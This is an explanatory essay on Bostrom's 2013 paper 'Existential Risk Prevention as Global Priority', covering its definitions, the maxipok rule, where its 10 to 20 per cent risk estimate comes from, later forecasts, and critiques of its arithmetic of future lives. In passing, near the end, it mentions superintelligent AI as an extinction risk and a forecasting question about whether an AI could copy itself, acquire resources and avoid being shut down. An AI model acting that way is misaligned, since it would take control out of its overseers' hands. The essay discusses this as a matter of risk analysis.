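# Nick Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) and its risk estimates

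## The paper and its argument

An existential risk is a danger that could cause the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or could permanently and drastically reduce what such life might achieve. An existential catastrophe happens when such a risk comes true, and it need not kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in the journal Global Policy in February 2013, he argued that people who want to benefit humankind as a whole should make reducing these risks their dominant concern. He based a rule for choosing among good causes on a judgement about how likely a catastrophe is and an estimate of how much value the future could hold.

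Bostrom was then a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty and director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists that he had founded in 2005. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its own account, after years of friction with the faculty.

### From 2002 to 2013

Much of the 2013 argument predates the institute. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already defined the concept, sorted the dangers into four classes and stated the rule of action. A year later, in "Astronomical Waste", he examined what humanity loses by delaying technological development. That paper is the source of the largest of the 2013 estimates of future lives and of the idea that even a delay of several million years matters little, so long as humanity eventually reaches a good future.

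The abstract of a 2011 draft, *The concept of existential risk*, proposed a better classification and a new way to think about sustainability. Bostrom (2011), in *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*, kept those aims and added the claim that reducing existential risk can serve as a "strongly action-guiding principle" for utilitarians. The published version kept this claim but softened "most important task" in the title to "global priority".

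### The definition and the grid

"Humanity" in the definition means any intelligent life that originates on Earth, where intelligence is the capacity for language, science, technology and cumulative culture. *Homo sapiens* could therefore evolve or re-engineer itself into something else without an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom adds that permanently preventing such change might itself be one. He counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that would be fairly benign on some theory of value, so an event need not be bad to meet the definition. A civilisation that realises a reasonably large part of its potential before dying with the universe has not gone extinct prematurely, and Bostrom counts this as an existential success.

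Bostrom defines risk relative to present knowledge, so an empty cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. He thinks most of the danger comes from human activity. Humanity has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so one of them is unlikely to end the species in the next hundred, but it has no such record with technologies that do not exist yet. He reports that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent total existential risk this century are "fairly typical" among people who have looked into it, and grants that they rest heavily on subjective judgement.

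Bostrom then classifies risks on a grid by scope and severity. Scope may be personal, local, global, trans-generational (affecting numerous generations) or pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations). Severity may be imperceptible, endurable or crushing (causing death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life). The loss of one hair is personal and imperceptible, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and crushing. Existential risks are pan-generational in scope and crushing in severity. A risk's seriousness also depends on its probability, which would form a third axis.

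The grid in Bostrom's 2002 paper had only six boxes, and its widest scope was "global". The 2013 paper adds the generational rows, which show how an existential catastrophe differs from a merely enormous one. A short-lived global tyranny could ruin the lives of everyone under it and still not be an existential catastrophe, because later generations would recover.

### Four classes of existential risk

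Most earlier discussion dealt only with extinction. Bostrom names four classes of existential risk and sorts them by how they relate to technological maturity, his term for a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

Human extinction means that humanity dies out before it reaches maturity, for instance after the impact of a very large asteroid. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that another intelligent species would evolve in the billion or so years before the sun overheats the Earth, especially if the catastrophe also killed the great apes. Even if one did, it might lack the qualities that people have reason to value.

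In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A stable global regime might block further technological change, using ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation to stay in power. Civilisation might also collapse and never recover, or collapse and recover in an endless cycle. Bostrom finds the endless cycle hard to believe, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilisation every time, too weak to wipe out the species, and impossible for later civilisations to learn to avoid.

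In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but permanently limits itself to a small part of the possible value. Bostrom's example is a world in which machines that are not conscious replace biological intelligence. Such a civilisation might be immensely rich and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

Subsequent ruination is the loss of a good future after a good start, perhaps through an encounter with hostile extraterrestrials. Bostrom includes it for completeness, since people alive now can do nothing about it beyond securing the good start.

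The 2002 classes (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) depended on whether humanity would become "posthuman". Technological maturity is a more neutral criterion, but the classification still involves value judgements. Bostrom acknowledges that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a judgement about what a good future contains. He says stagnation needs only a description. A description is enough to classify a future as stagnation, but hardly enough to show that stagnation is comparable in seriousness to extinction. If humanity lived contentedly for a billion years at a little above today's level of technology, it would have suffered an existential catastrophe in his sense, and readers who see no great loss there will disagree with him. Bostrom accepts that his definition has this consequence. In *Existential Risks FAQ*, a companion piece for general readers, Bostrom (2013)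 argues against halting technological progress partly because a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe.

### Parfit's comparison and the value of the future

To show how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than the worst disasters on record, Bostrom points out that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show on a chart of world population over the past century. Even a disaster that caused a sudden plunge in the curve would not illustrate the difference he has in mind, so he uses a thought experiment from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

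Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people think the opposite. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that billion years were a single day, five thousand years of civilisation would take up about four-tenths of a second. A war that kills 99 per cent leaves survivors whose descendants may live through the rest of the billion years.

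The comparison has this force only if the people who would have lived later count. Bostrom leaves that dispute open and works with a simplified version of one family of moral theories, in which a person's life usually has significant positive value and two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life of a given quality and length has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists.

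This last assumption combines two claims. Many people will agree that suffering in the year 3000 is no less bad for being far off, but fewer will agree that failing to create a happy person is a loss on the same scale as a death. Someone who rejects the second claim can still hold that the total war is worse, because it kills more people and ends projects that the living care about, while denying that it destroys a billion years' worth of value. If we accept both claims, the stakes become what Bostrom calls "literally astronomical", with at least 10^16 future lives on Earth alone and far more if civilisation spreads through space.

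Bostrom also gives reasons for preventing existential catastrophe that do not depend on adding up lives. One draws on the philosopher Robert Adams, who described the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would end or cripple that project. It would also frustrate many strong preferences and break a duty to pass on what earlier generations left. These considerations widen the support for reducing existential risk, but they do not give it the same priority as adding up lives does. Bostrom acknowledges that how bad such a catastrophe would be, and how highly prevention should rank, may vary substantially between moral theories.

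### Maxipok

Under the additive assumptions, an existential catastrophe would cause an enormous loss of expected value. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever people act from "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". His rule for such action, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

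Maxipok resembles the better-known rule maximin, which is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Bostrom shows that maximin fails here because nobody can reduce existential risk to zero. For example, a change in the state of the vacuum, triggered in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, might arrive at any moment and destroy everything. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever anyone does, so maximin would favour the action that brings the most benefit if the end is near. Suppose a government can spend a sum either on a programme that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent or on a festival. Maximin favours the festival, because in the worst case people would still have enjoyed it, while the programme would have been wasted. Maxipok favours the programme because it makes catastrophe less likely.

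Bostrom claims only limited authority for maxipok. He calls it "at best" a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion, since there are moral ends besides preventing catastrophe, and offers it as "an aid to prioritisation". He equates it with right action only "given certain assumptions". In 2002 he had also called it a kind of satisficing rule, one that aims for an outcome that is good enough. This is its most vulnerable feature, because a mediocre future and a splendid one both count as OK, and maxipok gives no reason to prefer the splendid one.

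### What the paper says about machine intelligence

Artificial intelligence has a smaller place in the 2013 paper than the paper's later reputation might suggest. Early on, Bostrom writes that advanced forms of "biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology, and machine intelligence" that might arrive in the coming decades appear to pose significant existential risks. Molecular nanotechnology is the hypothetical engineering of machines atom by atom. Near the end, he worries that new research money would go to minor risks that are easy to study within established disciplines, at the expense of "far more important risk areas". He lists machine superintelligence, meaning machine intellect far beyond the human level, first among these areas, before advanced nanotechnology, totalitarianism, risks related to the hypothesis that humans live in a computer simulation, and future synthetic biology.

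Bostrom gives no probability for any of the dangers in either list, so the paper cannot be cited for a figure on AI risk. He does not rank the dangers either. Machine intelligence comes last in the first list, first in the second, and third in the *Existential Risks FAQ* of the same year, after synthetic biology and nanotechnology weapons.

The remaining passages present machine intelligence as both a danger and a protection. Bostrom uses unconscious machines as his example of a flawed realisation, and suggests that undesirable competition within a large population of machine intelligences might erode a future that began well. But he also argues that a technologically mature civilisation would be superintelligent or could take advice from superintelligent machines, which is a reason to expect it to foresee dangers and survive them. Whether replacement by machines would be a catastrophe depends,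 in his view, on what the machines are like, and above all on the quality of their lives, if they have any.

A decade earlier, Bostrom had ranked the ways in which intelligent life might come to a sudden end, roughly by probability. He put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear holocaust and the shutdown of a simulation. As an example, he described a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The 2013 paper has no scenario of this kind, which may be partly because he was writing about AI elsewhere. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the institute by one of its longest-serving researchers, recounts that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and soon found the chapter on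 AI "getting out of hand". That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Why the subject was neglected

Bostrom suggests several reasons why existential risk is neglected despite the high stakes. Research suffers because the problem cuts across many disciplines and the biggest risks are hard to study with ready-made scientific methods. People also find it hard to think clearly about the end of humanity. He sees an economic obstacle to motivating action as well. Safety from existential catastrophe is a global public good, which means that nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's share takes nothing from another's. Markets tend to undersupply such goods because whoever provides them gets only a small part of the benefit. Even a world government acting for everyone alive would capture only the benefits to the living. Future people, who are far more numerous, would gladly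 pay for a little more caution now, but they cannot trade with people alive today.

Moral concern falls short of what is at stake because it does not grow in proportion to the number of people at risk (scope insensitivity). Bostrom quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that people who would never dream of hurting a child may respond to talk of extinction by wondering whether the species deserves to survive. Societies ordinarily learn to handle danger by trial and error, but this cannot work for an event that leaves nobody to learn from it. Bostrom also warns that governments could use speculative threats to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or curbs on civil liberties, which might increase existential risk overall.

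Bostrom supports his claim of neglect with a bar chart. In August 2012 he searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found far fewer papers on "human extinction" than on "dung beetle". *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated the exercise with Google Scholar for the period since 2018. It found 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for "human extinction", or 940 with "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" added to the search. Such counts are a rough measure. They depend a good deal on the search terms, and they miss work outside academia and papers on nuclear war or pandemics that never mention extinction. Work on existential risk as a whole was rare in 2012, though Bostrom himself notes that a great deal of academic literature bears on individual existential risks.

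### The rocket

The paper also proposes a different idea of sustainability, based on uncertainty about values. Bostrom argues that since people may not yet know what the best future would look like, it makes sense to keep options open and aim for a later humanity with better judgement, stronger coordination, more technology and uncorrupted values. The shortest path there may not be the safest. He compares developing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. A civilisation that keeps drawing before it can coordinate may one day draw a black ball, an easily made means of mass destruction against which no effective defence exists.

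Bostrom compares the human condition to a rocket in midair. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time and drift in space for even longer, but in midair it is running out of fuel. The crew could throttle back until the rocket hovers, which would make its position more sustainable for a while, but it would then crash. They would do better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. Bostrom argues that humanity should likewise seek a sustainable trajectory, even if that means passing through less sustainable states on the way.

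The rocket analogy explains why Bostrom does not want technology to stop, even though he expects the greatest dangers to come from new technology. It does not establish that humanity, like a rocket in midair, cannot safely stay where it is. A critic who believes that the present state could last, or that slower technological progress would be safer, can reject the analogy. Bostrom himself notes that engineers can work out the best rate at which to burn a rocket's fuel, whereas the problem of how to minimise existential risk "has no known solution".

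## The figure of 10 to 20 per cent and whether it can be trusted

Bostrom supports his "fairly typical" range of 10 to 20 per cent with one endnote, which cites two sources. The first is an informal poll with a median answer of 19 per cent. The second is a British government review of the economics of climate change, which used an annual rate equivalent to 9.5 per cent over a hundred years. Rounded, the two figures give the ends of his range. Both cover only the risk of human extinction, and total existential risk must be higher than that if permanent stagnation or a flawed realisation is at all likely.

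### The Oxford poll

The poll took place at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were the medians:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
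| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes together | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The estimated chances of disaster and of extinction differ much more for some risks than for others. Respondents thought it more likely than not that a natural pandemic would kill a million people, but put the chance of one killing everybody at 1 in 2,000. For AI, the median estimate was 5 per cent both for a billion deaths and for extinction, which suggests that they expected an AI disaster on that scale to leave few survivors or none.

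Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They do not report how many people answered. They left out blank responses, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case the published medians are too high. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an event more probable after seeing its possible causes listed separately. The respondents were attending a conference on global catastrophe, so they probably worry about it more than most people do, and an expert on pandemics has no special knowledge of nanotechnology weapons. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom notes that the respondents may not represent the wider expert community.

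### The Stern Review's 0.1 per cent

The second source is the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern's team saw no ethical reason to give less weight to the harm climate change would cause merely because the people harmed will live later. But they discounted the future by 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the possibility that humanity will not survive. If humanity has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each year, its chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.999 to the power of 100, or 90.5 per cent. The remaining 9.5 per cent is the figure in Bostrom's note.

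Stern's team assumed an extinction risk of almost 10 per cent a century for use in a discounting formula, and did not derive it from a study of asteroids, pandemics or weapons. They remarked that the risk seemed high, because a species that had always faced it would be remarkable for having lasted so long. At that rate, the chance of lasting even 10,000 years is below 1 in 20,000. A high figure was a cautious choice for Stern, since a higher extinction rate gives future harm less weight and so weakens the case for cutting emissions. It is not cautious in Bostrom's argument, where a higher rate makes prevention more urgent.

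Bostrom accurately describes the origin of the figure of 0.1 per cent a year, but later writers have not always done so. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, presented it as something "scientists have suggested", along with the 9.5 per cent over a century that follows from it.

### Leslie and Rees

Popular summaries often add two more figures, 30 per cent from the philosopher John Leslie and 50 per cent from the astronomer Martin Rees. Neither is in the 2013 paper, although Bostrom cites Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996) as one of the few scholarly treatments of human extinction and for its discussion of a statistical argument.

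Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review of Leslie's book by the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell, quotes the original wording. Leslie felt "inclined to say" that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". If the risk is the same in every century, the remaining 30 per cent chance of extinction works out at about 7 per cent a century, which is below Bostrom's range. Bracewell objected that Leslie discussed many separate dangers at length but declined to combine their probabilities, a routine calculation for an actuary.

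In an article written shortly before the book came out, Leslie gave a different number. He had first put the risk over five centuries at about 5 per cent, a "guesstimate" based on nuclear war, engineered disease, pollution and other dangers. He then raised it to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument, which he credits to the cosmologist Brandon Carter. This increased the risk per century from about 1 per cent to almost 10.

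The argument starts from Leslie's estimate that roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, people alive today have a fairly ordinary place in its history. If it lasts for many more centuries, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when we do. Leslie thinks we should be reluctant to believe that we are so exceptional, and that this should raise our estimate of early extinction. Applied mechanically to his own numbers, with a 1 in 10 chance of living now if extinction comes early and a 1 in 10,000 chance if humanity survives long, the argument would raise a starting estimate of 5 per cent to 98 per cent. Leslie stopped far short of this because he thought the argument had limits. His final figure therefore depends mostly on how far he trusted a disputed argument, and much less on what he knew about bombs or diseases.

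Rees's figure concerns a different outcome. Tickell's review of *Our Final Century*, *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (2003), quotes him as giving no better than even odds that "our present civilisation on earth" will last to the end of the century. Civilisation could collapse without anything close to extinction, and if it recovered, the collapse would not be an existential catastrophe. The book's subtitle, *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, makes the two outcomes easy to confuse. In 2017 Hulme, in *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, asked Rees for the basis of the calculation. Rees replied that "we can't really calculate it", and spoke of at least a 50 per cent risk of a very severe setback to civilisation. But CSER's *Will humans wipe out humanity?* (2019), a notice on the website of the Cambridge research centre that Rees co-founded, reproduces a passage from The Economist that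 misreports his 50 per cent as the risk of human extinction.

Bostrom had reviewed both figures in earlier work. *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (Bostrom 2006) quoted Rees's sentence about civilisation word for word. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) paraphrased it as the odds that humanity will survive the century, which is a much stronger claim. Bostrom listed it there with Leslie's 30 per cent, the legal scholar Richard Posner's judgement that the risk is "significant", and his own opinion from 2002 that it would be misguided to set the probability of existential disaster, with no time limit, below 25 per cent. The list mixed extinction, the fall of civilisation and existential disaster, over one century, five centuries and all time. Bostrom allowed that publication bias might explain the alarming picture, since people who think the danger severe are more likely to write books about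 it. He still found it noteworthy that everyone who had looked seriously at the matter saw a serious risk.

### Credence and the survival record

Bostrom can defend the estimate without relying on the poll. He defines risk relative to present knowledge, so he treats a probability as roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable person would have. In 2006 he illustrated this with the first atomic bomb test, before which there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but while anyone had reason to doubt it, the test was risky in the sense that matters for a decision. An estimate of 10 to 20 per cent therefore does not imply that one or two in ten planets like ours meet with disaster. However, a degree of belief is reasonable only if the evidence supports it.

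If natural hazards carried a 1 per cent risk of human extinction per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries, roughly the age of the species, would be about 1 in 500 million. The species has survived that long, so the true rate is almost certainly far lower. Bostrom adds that direct study of asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts also indicates a low risk.

He qualifies this in a note, saying that the historical record may make deadly events look rarer than they are, because nobody can observe a past in which their own species died out. Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this gap in the evidence an "anthropic shadow" in 2010. If one kind of impact always wiped out the ancestors of any observer, every observer would find a history without such impacts, however common they were across the universe. Evidence that would exist whether or not humans had survived, such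 as craters on the Moon, helps to reduce this bias.

Humanity's survival so far has almost no bearing on the risk from new technology. When Bostrom's paper appeared, humanity had lived with nuclear weapons for 68 years. Even if the total risk since 1945 had been 20 per cent a century, humanity would have had about an 86 per cent chance of surviving those years. We should therefore expect to have survived whether the risk is 20 per cent or close to zero. Past survival is little reason for reassurance, but it also gives no positive reason to believe the 20 per cent figure.

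### When the reassuring analysis is wrong

Bostrom takes his other argument, about mistakes in risk analysis, from a 2010 paper by the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand with Sandberg. When scientists calculate that a disaster is extremely improbable, the chance that their calculation contains a serious flaw may be much larger than the probability they calculated. The overall risk is then the risk if the analysis is sound, weighted by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed, weighted by the chance that it is flawed.

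Suppose physicists put the chance that an experiment destroys the Earth at one in a billion. Suppose also that one such analysis in a thousand has a crucial flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a thousand times one in ten thousand, or one in ten million. That is a hundred times the physicists' estimate, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

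The possibility of a flawed analysis is a good reason to distrust very small risk estimates, but it does not justify a figure of 10 or 20 per cent. In the example, the corrected risk is still tiny and depends on a guess about what happens if the analysis is wrong. Someone who calculates a 19 per cent risk of extinction should also allow for a flaw in the argument, and doing so may well lower the figure. Bostrom is justified in saying that the most reasonable estimate "might be substantially higher or lower". In his FAQ of the same year, he says more bluntly that the total level of existential risk cannot be rigorously quantified.

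### How people arrive at the numbers

Other researchers drew harsher conclusions from the same difficulty. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) wrote that no existing estimate of a high extinction risk had come from a rigorous and suitable method. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and judged each method by its rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups and usefulness for policy. They found no single best method, and they found that researchers in the field still often cite claims from poor applications of a method when sounder estimates exist.

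Beard and colleagues rated the doomsday argument very low on every criterion except accessibility. They noted that authors have used versions of it to support estimates ranging from a risk below 2.5 per cent over 5,100 years to one of 20 per cent in the next century. They still thought it had some use as a source of starting estimates, which matter more when later evidence is sparse.

Estimates based on data can differ just as widely. Some researchers multiply the probabilities of successive steps, for example that a laboratory worker catches a modified influenza virus and that the infection then escapes containment. Beard and colleagues report that two sets of authors applied the same simple model to that risk and produced estimates that differed by a factor of more than ten million. The model makes it easier to see where they disagree than a single overall guess would, but it does not show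 who is right.

For wider use, Beard and colleagues favour structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. The 2008 poll used none of these steps. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied that rigorous methods are harder for small groups to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this trade-off but thought the field was doing poorly enough that it could improve both rigour and ease of use. The philosopher David Thorstad also argues on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, that authors often publish high risk estimates with little supporting argument, and that others then defer to the numbers because of who proposed them. His complaint also applies to Bostrom's phrase "fairly typical". If the people who have examined an issue mostly know and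 read one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

### Later estimates

The best-known estimate since 2013 is from Ord, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent. He gave 1 in 10 to AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, about 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 to all natural risks together. The total falls within Bostrom's range, but it is hardly independent confirmation. Ord offered the figures as his own judgements and said they could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

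A more careful exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, produced lower numbers. Over several months, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions) made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and of catastrophe at 20 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at 1 per cent and 9 per cent. Both groups' median estimates for extinction were therefore below 10 per cent. The experts' 20 per cent does not support Bostrom, because it is an estimate for catastrophe, which humanity could survive. But the tournament does not refute him, because it did not measure his wider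 category of existential risk.

The two groups disagreed most sharply about AI. The AI experts gave a median of 3 per cent for extinction caused by AI, and the superforecasters 0.38 per cent. Some of the shorter-range questions have since resolved, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. An AI system did so in July 2025. This should lower confidence in the superforecasters' views on the speed of AI progress. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can underestimate that speed and still be right that AI will not kill everyone. The institute's follow-up found no clear link between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-run risk.

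Surveys of AI researchers give middling figures that depend on the wording. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question specified that this would happen because humans failed to control AI, the median rose to 10 per cent, even though an outcome cannot be more likely to happen in one particular way than to happen at all. Differences of a few percentage points between such surveys therefore mean little.

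Individual estimates vary even more. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go very badly with AI at 25 per cent, without defining the outcome precisely. In the same month the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. This claim is conditional, so it implies a high total risk only for readers who also expect somebody to build it.

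Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against a series of past extinctions, so the evidence has to come from events that happen earlier and more often. For nuclear war these include false alarms and crises, and for engineered pandemics, laboratory infections and failures of containment. For AI, forecasters can say in advance which test results or incidents would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with a small group of people worried about AI and a group of sceptics, whose median estimates of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were about 20 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The most informative question they found was whether evaluators would show before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that would have closed only a small part of the gap. Most of the disagreement came from general expectations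 about how quickly the world changes and how well societies respond to danger, and a few years of evidence may not change those much.

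## The number of future lives and what follows from it

Bostrom multiplies a reduction in existential risk by the number of future lives that a catastrophe would prevent, and concludes that reducing the risk is more important than anything else an altruist could do. A 20 per cent chance of catastrophe would not by itself support that conclusion. The dispute is mostly about whether humanity, if it survives this century, would go on to live all the lives he counts.

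### Three counts

Bostrom's smallest estimate of the number of future lives includes only biological humans who never leave Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people live on it at any one time, there will be 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a hundred years each. Bostrom's population figure is cautious, at roughly an eighth of the present population, but he is much less cautious in assuming that humanity survives for the whole billion years.

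For the second count, he adds the planets that humanity could reach before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. He puts the maximum distance at about 15 billion light-years, and a sphere of that radius contains ordinary matter equal to about 3 × 10^21 suns. If there is one star for every hundred solar masses, which seems to be what he means by a "luminosity ratio" of 100, that makes 3 × 10^19 stars. He supposes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people can live for a billion years. Each such planet adds 10^18 life-years, for a total of more than 10^34. Bostrom grants that several of these inputs are debatable, but thinks that an error of a few factors of ten hardly matters in a number this large.

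The third count replaces biological people with brain emulations, which are computer simulations detailed enough to reproduce a human brain's activity. Bostrom borrows an estimate that one star could power 10^42 operations per second. If a brain performs 10^17 operations per second, each star could run 10^25 minds at once, compared with an average of a million people per star in the second count. Since stars last about 5 billion years on average, the total is roughly 10^54 years of experience. Anyone who doubts that an emulation would be conscious has reason to discount this figure accordingly.

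| Who lives, and where | Life-years | Lives of 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10^18 | 10^16 |
| Biological humans in reachable space | 10^34 | 10^32 |
| Brain emulations in reachable space | 10^54 | 10^52 |

### Checking the arithmetic

Bostrom first considers cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. Multiplying this by 10^16 lives gives 10^8, or 100 million, which he correctly describes as a hundred times the value of a million lives.

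Two of Bostrom's other figures are wrong. He equates 10^54 years of emulated life with 10^71 computer operations, which is 10^54 multiplied by 10^17. But 10^17 is the number of operations per second, not per year, and a year has about 30 million seconds. The total should be about 10^78.

The second error is in Bostrom's closing comparison. He gives the estimate of 10^52 lives only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives, and then considers cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20. The product is 10^30 lives, but Bostrom writes that the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^20. A reader who could not reproduce the calculation asked about it in an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *help me understand this expected value calculation*. Both errors make Bostrom's numbers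 too small, so correcting them does not weaken his conclusion.

With 10^16 lives at stake, a change of one in ten million in total existential risk is worth a billion lives. Bostrom thinks saving a billion people would almost certainly shift the risk by more than that, so the shift would matter more than the lives saved. He does not say whether the risk would rise or fall. On his assumptions, then, the value of an ordinary good deed depends mainly on side effects that nobody can predict. Philosophers call this difficulty cluelessness, and it is as much a problem for his method as a reason to work on existential risk.

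### Risk per century and risk over a billion years

Thorstad (2023) gives the most detailed criticism of these calculations in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a working paper that the journal *Ethics* accepted. Thorstad grants Bostrom's additive view of value and disputes only the assumptions about risk and population.

He first distinguishes period risk, the chance of catastrophe within one stretch of time such as a century, from cumulative risk, the chance that it happens at least once over the whole future. A billion years is ten million centuries. If every century carries the same risk r, humanity's chance of surviving them all is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10^-8, r must be no higher than about 1.8 in a million (the working paper prints 1.6), which is around 100,000 times lower than 20 per cent. Bostrom's seemingly tiny reductions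 are in cumulative risk, so they may require an enormous fall in the risk per century. People alive now also have little control over the risk a million years from now.

Bostrom's calculation assumes that someone lowers this century's risk by 10^-8 and that later generations stay safe through their own efforts or luck. The objection would be decisive if the person who lowered the risk also had to make every later century safe, but the calculation doesn't require that. Bostrom still needs some reason to expect later generations to stay safe, because the more likely a later catastrophe is, the further the expected number of future lives falls below the 10^16 that the Earth could hold.

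### Why a high risk makes the future smaller

If the risk stays at 20 per cent in every century, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving one century, 64 per cent for two and about 11 per cent for ten. Added up over all future centuries, these chances come to four, so humanity can expect to complete four more centuries. With a billion lives in each, the expected future on Earth is 4 billion lives instead of 10^16. Cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 adds that fraction of this century's billion lives and of the 4 billion expected afterwards, or 50 lives, compared with 100 million by Bostrom's multiplication.

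Thorstad calculates the expected future for constant risks of 20, 1 and 0.1 per cent. The same formula gives the other entries below.

| Risk in every century | Expected future lives on Earth | Expected lives saved by cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 billion | 50 |
| 1% | about 100 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 6 × 10^15 | about 60 million |
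| None | 10^16 | 100 million |

Thorstad shows in a companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, that a high level of existential risk can weaken the case for reducing it, although people usually cite high risk as a reason to pay attention. If each century is equally valuable and equally dangerous, halving this century's risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. With a higher risk there is more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth one extra century of human life. Even cutting the risk from 20 to 2 per cent in every century would add only 45 centuries.

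The correction can change practical advice. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophe. One of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad added a 20 per cent background risk, which remains whatever happens to biological risk, and assumed the programme would affect only the present century. The cost per year of life rose to between $35,000 and $100,000, whereas the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

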